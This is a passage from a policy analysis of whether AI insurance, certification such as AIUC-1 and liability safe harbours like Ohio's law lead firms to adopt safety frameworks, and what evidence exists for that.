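AIUC has an interest in making the problem sound urgent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some industry figures consider the warnings overblown and part of an effort to sell new products. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC accepts that ordinary insurance will not be enough for catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control, and suggests catastrophe bonds, a shared fund for developers and government support. A premium discount is therefore least likely to help with the risks that frontier safety frameworks address.

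*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments buying AI should require its developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers would then have influence even over developers that no safety law binds. Two of the paper's contributors work at AIUC. The paper also recommends safe harbours for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith, but these would not protect the developers themselves.

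### Whether liability has led firms to adopt frameworks

There is little evidence that the prospect of a legal defence has led firms to adopt safety frameworks. Ohio's law, which offers such a defence to businesses that adopt a recognised framework, should provide the best evidence, but there does not seem to be a published count of how many adopted one because of it. Businesses do not have to register, and they have no reason to claim the defence until someone sues.

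Researchers could ask firms in Ohio and in states without a law like Ohio's when they wrote their security programmes. Without that comparison, a rise in new programmes in Ohio after 2018 would be weak evidence that the law had an effect, since customers and news of large data breaches gave firms everywhere reasons to improve their security.

The AIUC-1 certificate gave ElevenLabs an insurance policy and something to show cautious customers. Zeltser thinks demand from buyers is the clearest reason for a company to seek the certificate, which would make it more a market signal than protection from liability.

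There is slightly better evidence that liability discourages firms from adopting frameworks. Prakash, for example, blamed the slow American uptake of ISO 14001 on firms' fear that audits would produce incriminating evidence.

Colorado's change of law could provide new evidence about why firms adopt frameworks. Shook, Hardy & Bacon think many firms had already adopted procedures for the 2024 Act and will now have to decide whether to keep them. If a firm drops its NIST-aligned programme, it probably built it for legal reasons, which could include avoiding the state's penalties as well as defending itself against lawsuits. Any firm that keeps paying for its programme must have some other use for it.
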